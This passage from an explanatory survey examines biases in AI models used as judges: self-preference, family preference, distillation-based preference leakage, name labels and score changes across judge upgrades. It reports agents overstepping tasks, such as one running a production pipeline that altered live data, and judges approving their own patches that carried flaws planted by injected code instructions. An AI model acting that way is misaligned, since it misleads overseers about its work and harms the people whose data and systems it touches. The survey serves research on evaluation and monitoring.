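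One proposed remedy is to have judges reason before voting. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced harmful self-preference, with Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate in mathematics falling from 57% to 19%. But Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results when they tested reasoning with their control. The same model's excess in mathematics was 9 points without reasoning and 19 points with it, although the first figure comes from only 29 examples and the second from 148. Reasoning may help a judge find the right answer without making it fairer to other models.

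### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to compare answers that are about equally good, so that an unbiased judge has no reason to favour either. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 general requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same request counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other.

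Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. A vote for its own answer counted only if the model chose that answer both times. For a baseline, the model also judged pairs of equally good answers from other models, with one answer in each pair designated as the target. The bias score is the rate at which the model chose its own answer minus the rate at which it chose the target.

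LongCat-Flash-Chat, an open model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest bias score, at +0.307. It chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, at −0.229, because it chose its own answer only 19.3% of the time. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

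A score near zero doesn't always mean a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001, but it chose its own answer in both orders less than 1% of the time, and the same was true of the target's answer, so its votes depended almost entirely on the order. Yang and colleagues therefore also checked whether each model could recognise the better answer when the two answers' scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models did so at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. Neither this ability nor the quality of a model's own answers predicted its bias.

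These scores depend on the two models that decided which answers were equal. If those models slightly overrated Claude's answers, a fair Claude would vote against its own answers and appear biased against them. The baseline can't correct this because it contains none of Claude's answers. Having other judges read the same pairs would help. If those judges also chose LongCat's answers about 74% of the time, LongCat's votes for itself would reflect the quality or style of its answers rather than who wrote them.

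Human judgments give the equal-quality labels some support. Three experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality. Yang and colleagues then compared these groupings with the automatic labels on pairs chosen to be difficult, and the two agreed on 79.8% of them. But only three of the 100 requests involved writing code, so the bias scores are weak evidence of how these models would judge programs.

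Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in four of the models that favoured themselves. Each judge picked the better answer on five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and the majority of its five verdicts decided the winner. The average bias fell by 31.5%. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%, while the other three models' bias fell by less than 20% on average.

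### Testing current models against human work

The judges in these experiments are now old. A similar test of current judges could use tasks that people still do better than models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. An earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), included tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects.

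If a model's output falls short of a professional standard and the model still chooses it over human work that meets the standard, the quality of the output can't justify the choice. The model may favour its own output, but it may also be unable to recognise work that meets the standard, or it may prefer model-written work in general. Asking each model to choose between the human work and another model's output would help separate these explanations.

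### Rating code in the conversation that produced it

Coding agents often have to judge whether their own patches are correct. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that the same model can rate the same patch differently depending on where the patch appears.

They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0.5. GPT-5 wrote patches for SWE-bench tasks, the benchmark's tests showed which patches worked, and GPT-5 rated each patch for correctness:

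| Where GPT-5 rated its patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message | 0.99 |
| In the same reply that contained the patch | 0.89 |
| In its next reply | 0.92 |

Ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same positions, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. The effect was also weaker for other models' work in most other combinations of model and task. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on another model's patches could therefore overestimate how well it will check its own.

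Simply telling a model that it had written the patch typically changed the score it gave by less than half a point out of ten. The effect was larger only when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply. In one test, instructions planted in the code had led the model to write patches with security flaws. Models were five times as likely to approve these patches when they appeared as the models' own earlier replies. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias, but moving the patch to a new conversation did.

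An AUROC of 0.99 is far higher than most judges reach on model-written code, so the exact figures may not apply to other tasks. Khullar and colleagues also studied short exchanges rather than long agent runs.

### What an outside judge removes

When a closed model from one company judges a small open-weight coding model from another, it isn't grading its own output. The judge also reads the rollout in a new conversation, which avoids the drop in accuracy that Khullar and colleagues found. If the results table excludes the judge's own output, self-preference can't affect the scores, although the judge may still favour models related to it.

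The problem returns if the judge's own model is in the table, which is common because developers like to show how close a small model comes to a leading one. In this invented example, the judge accepts 95% of correct programs from every model. It accepts 20% of incorrect programs from other models but 30% of its own:

| Model | True success rate | Judged rate | Judged rate without self-preference |
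|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own model | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Rival large model | 0.62 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Small open coder | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Self-preference makes the judge's model score higher than a rival that is actually better. It also widens the measured gap between the small coder and the judge's model from 15 points to 19. The true gap is 20 points, so the biased figure is closer to the truth, but only because the judge's leniency had already shrunk the measured gap. The comparison between the small coder and the rival doesn't change.

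Self-preference can affect every row of a results table if the score is a win rate against reference answers that the judge wrote. The judge is then comparing the small coding model's answers with its own, even if the judge's model isn't in the table. Using reference answers from a model other than the judge avoids this.

If the table has to include the judge model, developers can score every row with execution checks or with another judge that isn't in the table. Changing the judge for only that row would not work, because one judge may be stricter than the other.

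## Whether judges favour related models

*Family preference* is a judge's tendency to give extra credit to models from its own developer or model series. Excluding the judge's own model from the results table can still leave related models in it. A small open-weight coder can be related to its judge in two ways. The judge may be a larger model from the same series, as when one of Alibaba's large Qwen models grades a small Qwen coder. Or another company may have trained the coder on output from the judge's family.

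In the additive model, family preference is a pair effect. Like self-preference, it is hard to measure because models related to the judge may be better than the other models in the table.

### Comparing judges on the same candidate

Awuni and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. They used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied answers to 194 general chat prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. With six pairs of families, two orders and four judges, there were 9,312 judgments. No judge read its own answers, so same-family answers always came from a different model in the judge's family.

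A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, averaged over the two orders. Let P(*j*, *c*) be the average score that judge family *j* gave candidate family *c*. Every comparison splits one point between two candidates, so every judge's average is 0.5 and severity drops out of the additive model:

P(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + quality of *c* + pair effect of *j* and *c*

The obvious way to measure Qwen's bias is to subtract the Qwen judge's average score for the other three families from its score for Qwen. With four families, the result for family *f* equals

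4/3 × (quality of *f* + pair effect of *f* with itself)

So a completely fair judge would look biased if its relatives wrote better answers. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the candidate fixed and changed the judge. They subtracted the average score that the other three judges gave Qwen from the score that the Qwen judge gave it. Qwen's quality appears in both numbers and cancels, leaving

4/3 × pair effect of *f* with itself

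(The factor of 4/3 appears because the qualities and pair effects each sum to zero, so the other three values average minus one-third of the family's own.)

The two methods give very different results:

| Candidate family | Score from its own family's judge | Average score from the other judges | Bias, comparing candidates | Bias, comparing judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 points | +7.6 points |
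| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 points | +8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | +7.6 points |

When the candidate is fixed, Qwen and Yi show the same lift from a related judge. The lifts for all four families are statistically significant and average 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Comparing different candidates makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair, but Qwen had the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, and this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with ability across the four families.

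The lift slightly overstates how much a judge raises a related model's score, because the other three judges also favour their own families, and in these comparisons favouring one model lowers another's score. Measured against the average of all four judges, a related judge adds about 5 points.

The effect also depends on the panel. Without the Qwen judge, the average lift falls to 3.7 points. The judges changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. These pairs count as ties, which hides any family preference. Gemma changed its choice in 78.8% of pairs, so it must often have been choosing by position. Random error alone would produce at most 50%, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time contradicts itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The lift was 21.1 points on pairs where the judges were consistent, but those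 pairs are unrepresentative and include relatively few of Gemma's judgments.

Even a few points can matter on a close leaderboard. A panel in which one judge was related to one candidate changed the result of 18.5% of comparisons, relative to a panel that represented all four families equally.

### Human labels and familiar text

Awuni and colleagues also checked whether human opinions could explain the effect. Three language-technology researchers chose between the answers in 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. One annotator failed quality criteria that the team had set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs (Cohen's kappa 0.48), and all four judges gave usable verdicts on 248 of these.

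In a regression on those pairs, an answer had about 45% higher odds of winning when the judge was related to the model that wrote it (coefficient 0.370). Adding the human choice to the regression changed the coefficient to 0.382, so human-rated quality did not explain the effect. But this result was almost certain, because every answer had one related judge and three unrelated ones, so good answers were no more likely than bad ones to have a related judge. A more informative check would test whether the related judge's extra votes went to answers that the humans also preferred.

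Another possible explanation is that judges prefer text that resembles what they would write. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and a high average means the text is predictable to the model. Awuni and colleagues measured this average for the first 400 characters of each answer. Per token, the judges assigned related models' answers about twice the probability they assigned other models' answers.

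Adding this measure to a regression on the full data reduced the coefficient for related judges from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. The odds advantage of having a related judge fell from about 35% to 12%.

This doesn't establish that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the other coefficients even if the variable isn't a cause. Shared training data, for example, could make a related model's answers both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. Predictable text might also be better in some way that the judge correctly rewards. Researchers could test the familiarity explanation by rewriting answers to make them more or less predictable without changing their quality.

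### Comparing judges with human scores

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used human scores to adjust for answer quality. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families responded to 596 prompts, which asked them to answer questions or summarise articles. Each model then scored all 5,364 answers on six dimensions, such as completeness and logical correctness. Three trained people scored the same answers with the same rubric.

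The regression for a score given by judge *j* is

score = *α* + *δⱼ* + *βⱼ* × *S* + *γⱼ* × [own answer] + *λ* × [relative's answer] + *η* + *ε*

Each term accounts for a different influence on the score:

- *α* is a baseline, and *δⱼ* is how much higher or lower judge *j* scores in general.
- *S* is the average human score for the answer, and *βⱼ* is how closely the judge's scores follow it.
- *γⱼ* is self-preference. The bracket beside it equals 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise.
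- *λ* is family preference, with one value per family. Its bracket equals 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote the answer.
- *η* allows for dimensions on which judges score higher or lower than people do.
- *ε* is whatever remains.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges favoured models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave extra credit to both older Claude models. The GPT and Claude results held when the researchers adjusted for answer length, left out the weakest models, and used judges from other families instead of people as the reference.

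The adjustment for quality is less reliable than in Awuni and colleagues' design because it depends on the human scores, which were noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28. Alpha can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the scores are high, as they were here, and all three people gave the same score 81% of the time. If the human scores miss some of what makes GPT answers good, that quality can be mistaken for family preference.

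The regression also has no term for the model that wrote the answer. If all the judges rated GPT's style more highly than people do, the GPT judges would appear to favour their own family even though the other judges had the same preference. Every judge scored every answer, so a regression on the same data could include this term.

Llama shows a small lift in one of the two experiments and none in the other. The experiments used different Llama versions and different kinds of scoring, and either could explain the different results.

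A judge's preference for related models can vary by task. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) had large models compare feedback written by small ones, holding the candidate fixed as Awuni and colleagues did. Gemma 2 27B gave the 9-billion-parameter model in its family a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other judges did, and Llama's lift was 2.6 points. But Qwen 2.5 72B rated the small Qwen model 2.8 points lower than the other judges did, although its lift on the chat prompts was 7.6 points. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's family preference once and subtract the same amount on every task.

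### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge could overrate a related model without preferring its style. If both models have learned the same false claim, the judge will accept wrong answers based on it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by comparing models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Raw agreement would be misleading, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore used

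similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with these accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. The formula resembles Cohen's kappa, but it uses the probabilities the models assign to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine open models judged free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. Adjusting for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained statistically significant for all nine.

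In one example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its sibling Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama got 51%. If both models did equally well on the free-text version as on the multiple-choice one, and the judge accepted 90% of correct answers from each, it would have to accept 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and 43% of Llama's to produce those acceptance rates. A lower true-negative rate for the judge's relative would therefore be enough to reverse the two models' ranking.

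These correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, but they suggest that family labels are only a rough guide to which judges will overrate which models. Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. Choosing a judge from another company therefore reduces the risk of shared mistakes but doesn't remove it.

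*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on mathematics, logic puzzles and knowledge questions with known answers. The judges were 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Judges also accepted more wrong answers when the other model's solutions resembled their own in wording and content, even across families.

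The family comparison has the same weakness as the candidate comparison in the chat experiment. A strong judge's relatives tend to be strong too, and Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' mistakes are harder to catch. Some of the extra wrong acceptances may therefore come from the relatives' ability rather than their relationship to the judge.

When the judge only has to decide whether code works, shared mistakes matter more than a preference for familiar style. If the judge and the coding model are wrong in the same way about how a library function behaves, running the code would help catch the error, but asking the judge to ignore style would not.

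### Ancestry that a company name hides

Developers often train a small model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher), a practice called *distillation*. The student's name usually identifies the company that trained it or the model it started from, not the teacher.

One coding example is SWE-agent-LM-32B, which its developers made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on coding runs by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oderinwale used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often different agents performed each type of action, such as searching, editing and testing. The divergence is 0 when two agents perform the same types of action in the same proportions and 1 when they have no types of action in common.

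| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B and its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.250 |
| Different generations within a model family | 0.518 |
| The same model in two different scaffolds | 0.533 |

The student behaved more like its teacher than models from the same family typically behaved like each other. Both had the same most distinctive habit, running a test immediately after creating a file. A developer who chose a Claude judge because it came from a different company than Qwen would have chosen a judge from the teacher's family.

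Oderinwale measured behaviour, not judging, so this doesn't show that Claude would overrate the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) tested more generally whether judges overrate their own students. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers, and had the teachers judge the resulting students against each other.

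The preference leakage score compares the same student's win rates under two judges, its own teacher and the other student's teacher. For each student, it is the win rate when its own teacher judges minus the average under both teachers, divided by that average. The final score is the average of the two students' results. If two students each had an average win rate of 50%, a score of 23.6% would mean that, on average, they won about 62% of the time under their own teacher and 38% under the other.

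| Teachers of the two students | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage is widespread, but all the large scores involve Gemini. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama favour similar answers, while Gemini favours different ones. Because the judges compare the students' answers directly, we also can't tell from a score which of the two judges is responsible for it.

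A second experiment varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Who wrote the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, with new prompts | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
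| A more distant relative of the judge | 2.8% |

The effect was almost as strong when it passed through an intermediate student, so a coder's immediate training data may not reveal its connection to the judge. It was much weaker when the judge was only a relative of the teacher. Li and colleagues tested distant relatives using the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, which may also have been less consistent. Current Claude models are several generations newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so any preference they have for SWE-agent-LM-32B could be small.

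The smallest students in three model series, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, had higher bias scores than larger models in the same series. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn the teacher's repeated surface features, such as formatting. The bias score also rose with the share of training data that came from the teacher, with no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared.

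When asked directly to identify their students' answers, the judges did little better than guessing, but a small trained classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a later test, with Gemini 2.0 replacing the retired Gemini 1.5, a separate model rewrote the answers to remove particular features. Rewriting the style reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and rewriting the format reduced it to 9.8%. Surface features therefore seem to account for much of the effect, although a rewrite can also change an answer's quality.

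### Evidence from code

There appears to be no published measurement of family preference on coding rollouts. The closest work is by Li and colleagues, whose prompts included programming questions. These showed more preference leakage than mathematics questions did. But the judges compared chat answers rather than full runs, and the study did not use tests to determine which program was correct.

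*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* did have tests, and it calculated a "bias coefficient" for every combination of judge and coding model, defined as the judge's acceptance rate minus the true success rate (*q* − *p* in the earlier notation). It analysed self-preference, not family preference, and the experiment used models that are now old and tasks that were single functions.

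The bias coefficient also changes with a model's success rate, even when the judge treats every model alike, so it doesn't measure family preference alone. The lenient judge from the earlier example inflates low success rates the most, so it would appear to favour a weak model from its own family just because that model fails often.

A better test would give a related judge and several unrelated judges the same failed rollouts, some from the related judge's sibling model and some from other models, then compare how often each judge accepted each group. If the related judge was more lenient only with its sibling, general leniency couldn't explain the difference. The same comparison on successful rollouts would show whether the related judge also rejects fewer of its sibling's correct programs.

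### When the judge knows the author's name

In the experiments above, judges could respond to the work itself. A judge that sees the name of the model that did the work may also respond to what it has learned about that model, or to whether the name is its own. The name can appear in a coding rollout through the system prompt, a commit message or a comment in the code.

Experimenters can isolate this effect by changing only the name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) used a task in which models selected parts of a narrative, so that writing style could not reveal the author. Without names, most judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but this apparent self-preference disappeared after adjustments for quality and severity. With names, the most common pattern was to raise scores for selections labelled as the judge's own and lower them for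 those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

Judges can also favour text labelled with an unrelated model's name. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged each other's writing under true and false names. The name "Claude" raised scores most, whichever model had written the text. In one of the false-label tests, the highest score was 60.7%, which Gemini gave to ChatGPT's text labelled as Claude's.

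Current judges also differ in which names they favour. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude scored texts 0.28 higher on average when they carried a rival's name, while a Google judge scored them 0.18 lower. The effect also varied with the text, and Claude's preference for rival names reached 0.77 for one text about chess. In a second study, 62% of the Google judge's bias stayed the same across texts, compared with only 19% of Claude's, so correcting Claude's scores by its average bias would leave most of the error.

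These three experiments used prose, but Zhao and colleagues used pairs of code samples. One of the notes they added to the pairs was a source label, meant to represent a judge from the same model family as one candidate. A label can show how a judge reacts to a claim about who wrote the code, but not whether it would favour its own family's code without the label.

Deleting names from rollouts is easy and prevents a judge from reacting to them directly. But the coder's style and mistakes remain, so a related judge could still overrate the work.

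## What happens to scores when the judge changes

Developers switch judges to avoid one related to the model being scored, because a better model comes out, or because they have to. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay study, when the provider reclassified it as a legacy model. If a small coder's measured success rate rises from 50% to 58% after a switch, the coder may have improved, or the new judge may be more lenient. To find out, the developer can have both judges score the same saved rollouts. Any difference beyond random error then comes from the judge.

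A judge can change even if the underlying model stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on whether the judge or the judged system caused a change in scores, simulated new judges either by substituting a smaller model or by keeping the same model and instructing it to choose the lower score when in doubt between two.

### Shift, reordering and collapse

Suppose a judge scores five rollouts out of 10, and a rollout passes if it scores at least 6. A new judge's scores could differ in any of these ways:

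| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Rollouts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6 | C, D, E |
| New judge: shift | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7 | B, C, D, E |
| New judge: reordering | 7 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 | A, C, E |
| New judge: collapse | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | All five |

The shift raises the pass rate from 60% to 80%, but the developer can easily undo this by raising the threshold to 7, so that the same three rollouts pass as before.

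The reordering leaves the mean and the pass rate unchanged, but A now passes, D now fails, and the best rollout is C instead of E. These changes matter to anyone who uses the scores to pick the best rollout or choose training data.

The mean also stays at 6 when every score collapses to 6. Every rollout then passes at a threshold of 6 and none passes at 7, so no threshold reproduces the old pass rate of 60%.

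Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe all three changes with one formula for a judge's score:

score = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*)

Here *z* is a list of the judge's assessments on separate criteria, such as correctness and clarity, and *w* is the weight of each criterion. The offset *b* raises or lowers every total equally, and *g* converts the total into the final score. Changing *b* alone shifts the scores, while changing the relative weights reorders them. If *g* becomes nearly flat, so that very different totals produce the same score, the scores collapse.

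Suppose one rollout gets 8 for correctness and 4 for clarity, and another gets 7 and 8. If the old judge gives correctness 80% of the weight, both rollouts score 7.2. If the new judge weights the criteria equally, they score 6 and 7.5. Because the two old scores are identical, no formula can convert them into the new ones, and the developer has to score the rollouts again.

### Three judge upgrades

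Zhang and Yang tested the effect of replacing an open-weight judge with the next version in its series. They used Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 (both 27 billion parameters), Gemma 3 and 4 (27 and 31 billion), and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 (both 24 billion). The judges scored 348 research proposals rather than code. The proposals came from machine-learning conference submissions, so human reviewers' scores and lists of defects were available for comparison.

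Of these proposals, 48 served as *anchors*, a fixed set that every judge scores so that the judges can be compared. They included 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The results for the other proposals were:

| Upgrade | Average change, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
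| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Qwen's change was mostly a shift, and it was almost the same size on the anchors (0.31 standard deviations). The new version was also better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones.

Gemma's average change is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter, but it combines large changes in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated highest. This reordering looks like an improvement, because Gemma 4's scores correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A developer might therefore want the new judge even though its scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

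Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, but its predecessor did not. The failure was in turning this assessment into a number. Changing the sampling temperature didn't help, but rewording the rubric without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores. The rewording had little effect on the predecessor.

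Some of the turnover in the top 30% is random error. When Zhang and Yang had each judge score the proposals a second time, 24% of the old Qwen's top 30% changed, and 29% of the new Qwen's. After subtracting this kind of turnover, they attribute 12 points to the Qwen upgrade, 35 to Gemma and 14 to Mistral. (These figures imply total turnover of about 38%, 52% and 34%, which doesn't match the table for Gemma or Mistral. The handling of ties may be the reason, since a judge that gives 93% of proposals the same score can't really pick a top 30%.)

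Two of these three upgrades made the judge more lenient, although people often expect newer judges to be stricter. DeepSeek's stronger "pro" model was also more lenient than "flash", by 0.42 standard deviations on the anchors. But GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the other proposals. The direction of the change therefore has to be measured each time the judge changes.

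To test whether differences in factual knowledge caused the versions to disagree, Zhang and Yang also gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual notes about each proposal. The notes narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and irrelevant notes had at least as much effect. But Zhang and Yang deliberately left out evaluative comments, and the notes mentioned only about 5% of the known defects, so notes from an expert might still help.

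### The same upgrades on code

In a separate test, the six judges reviewed 48 short Python programs, 24 of them correct and 24 with a planted bug. The same upgrades had quite different effects here:

- **Qwen:** there was no clear shift (0.08 standard deviations more lenient, with an interval that includes zero), and the two versions ranked the programs very similarly.
- **Gemma:** the average change was again uncertain, at 0.19 stricter. The new version was much better at separating correct programs from buggy ones, as it had been with proposals.
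- **Mistral:** the scores did not collapse. The average rose from 5.04 to 6.83, a shift of 0.79 standard deviations, while the ability to separate correct from buggy programs fell only slightly.

With a pass mark of 6, Mistral's average program would go from failing to passing. A developer who tested the upgrade only on proposals would have rejected a judge that still works on code, while testing only on code would have missed the collapse on proposals. The code sample is small, though, and contains only short programs, not a coding agent's full rollouts. Zhang and Yang also didn't have the judges score the programs a second time, as they had with the proposals, so it's unclear how much of the remaining reordering is random error.

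### Testing a new judge on anchors

Zhang and Yang propose a test that takes about 200 calls to the judges and comes before the new judge scores anything important. Both judges score the anchors several times, and the developer then checks for each kind of change:

| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Have the scores collapsed? | More than half the scores are the same, or sound and flawed anchors get nearly equal scores | Don't use the new judge |
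| Has the order changed? | The two judges' rankings agree less than either judge's repeated rankings do | Score everything again, or keep the old judge |
| Have the scores shifted? | The judges put more than 10% of anchors on opposite sides of the pass mark | Convert the scores, using the anchors |

The order of the checks matters, because converting scores is useless after a collapse and can't repair a reordering.

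Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tested them on the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. The test found no collapse in either pair and recommended converting the scores. In a follow-up on 220 more proposals for the GPT pair, the two versions gave different pass-or-fail results in 33% of cases before conversion and 19% after.

However, these trials used only the checks for collapse and shift. The check for a change in order would have given a different result for the GPT pair. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the two GPT versions agreed with each other at 0.85 on the anchors, while repeated rankings by the same version agreed at 0.89 and 0.92. Read literally, the table therefore requires scoring everything again. It also requires this for all three open-weight upgrades, including Qwen's, which Zhang and Yang treat mainly as a shift. Because every upgrade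 fails this check, it isn't much use for choosing between actions unless the developer decides how large a drop in agreement is acceptable.

The anchors can also misstate the size of a shift. They put Gemma's shift at 0.30 when it was 0.11, and GPT's at 0.45 when it was 0.73. About 24 anchors were enough to classify a working judge, provided they included both sound and flawed items. For a small coding model, the anchors should be its own rollouts on the same tasks, with execution checks to show which are correct.

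It takes fewer calls just to detect a shift. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of judge versions, and all five differed in severity, by up to 133 points in 1,000. Rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five differences, though detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

### Larger and newer judges

Upgrading the judge can change the scores without making the judge more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series as judges. The judges mostly chose the better of two answers, using four sets of general questions and answers with human labels.

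The only statistically robust gains came when Qwen models grew from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and only on two of the four datasets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. Larger models did better still, reaching 68% at 32 billion parameters, but on another dataset the largest model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (77% against 78%). Successive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points on the paired comparisons.

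Two judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. If each is right on 80% of pairs, they can disagree on up to 40% of them when their mistakes fall on different pairs. Yang and colleagues' results therefore don't show that a developer could swap one MiniMax release for another without affecting a ranking.

Adding harmless filler to an answer changed fewer of the stronger judges' verdicts, about 13% for the MiniMax judges compared with about 55% for the smallest Qwen. No judge was best on every dataset, so a leaderboard that ranks judges on general questions is weak evidence about which one to use for code.

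### Harm scores for coding sessions

Switching to a judge from another developer tends to change rankings more than upgrading within a series. When Zhang and Yang compared judges from different families, 40% to 77% of the proposals in one judge's top 30% were not in the other's.

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) shows how much scores for coding agents can differ between judges. Sixteen judges read 2,904 coding sessions and scored the harm in each from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic). Most of the content came from real sessions, but a model had inserted failures such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions. A more elaborate setup, with several models given details of the inserted failures, produced reference scores.

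Apollo Research describes two sessions on which the judges disagreed. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, making changes to live data that would be hard to reverse. In the other, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file, correctly noting that such tokens are public by design.

| Session | Reference | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
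|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the production pipeline | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Saved the public token | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

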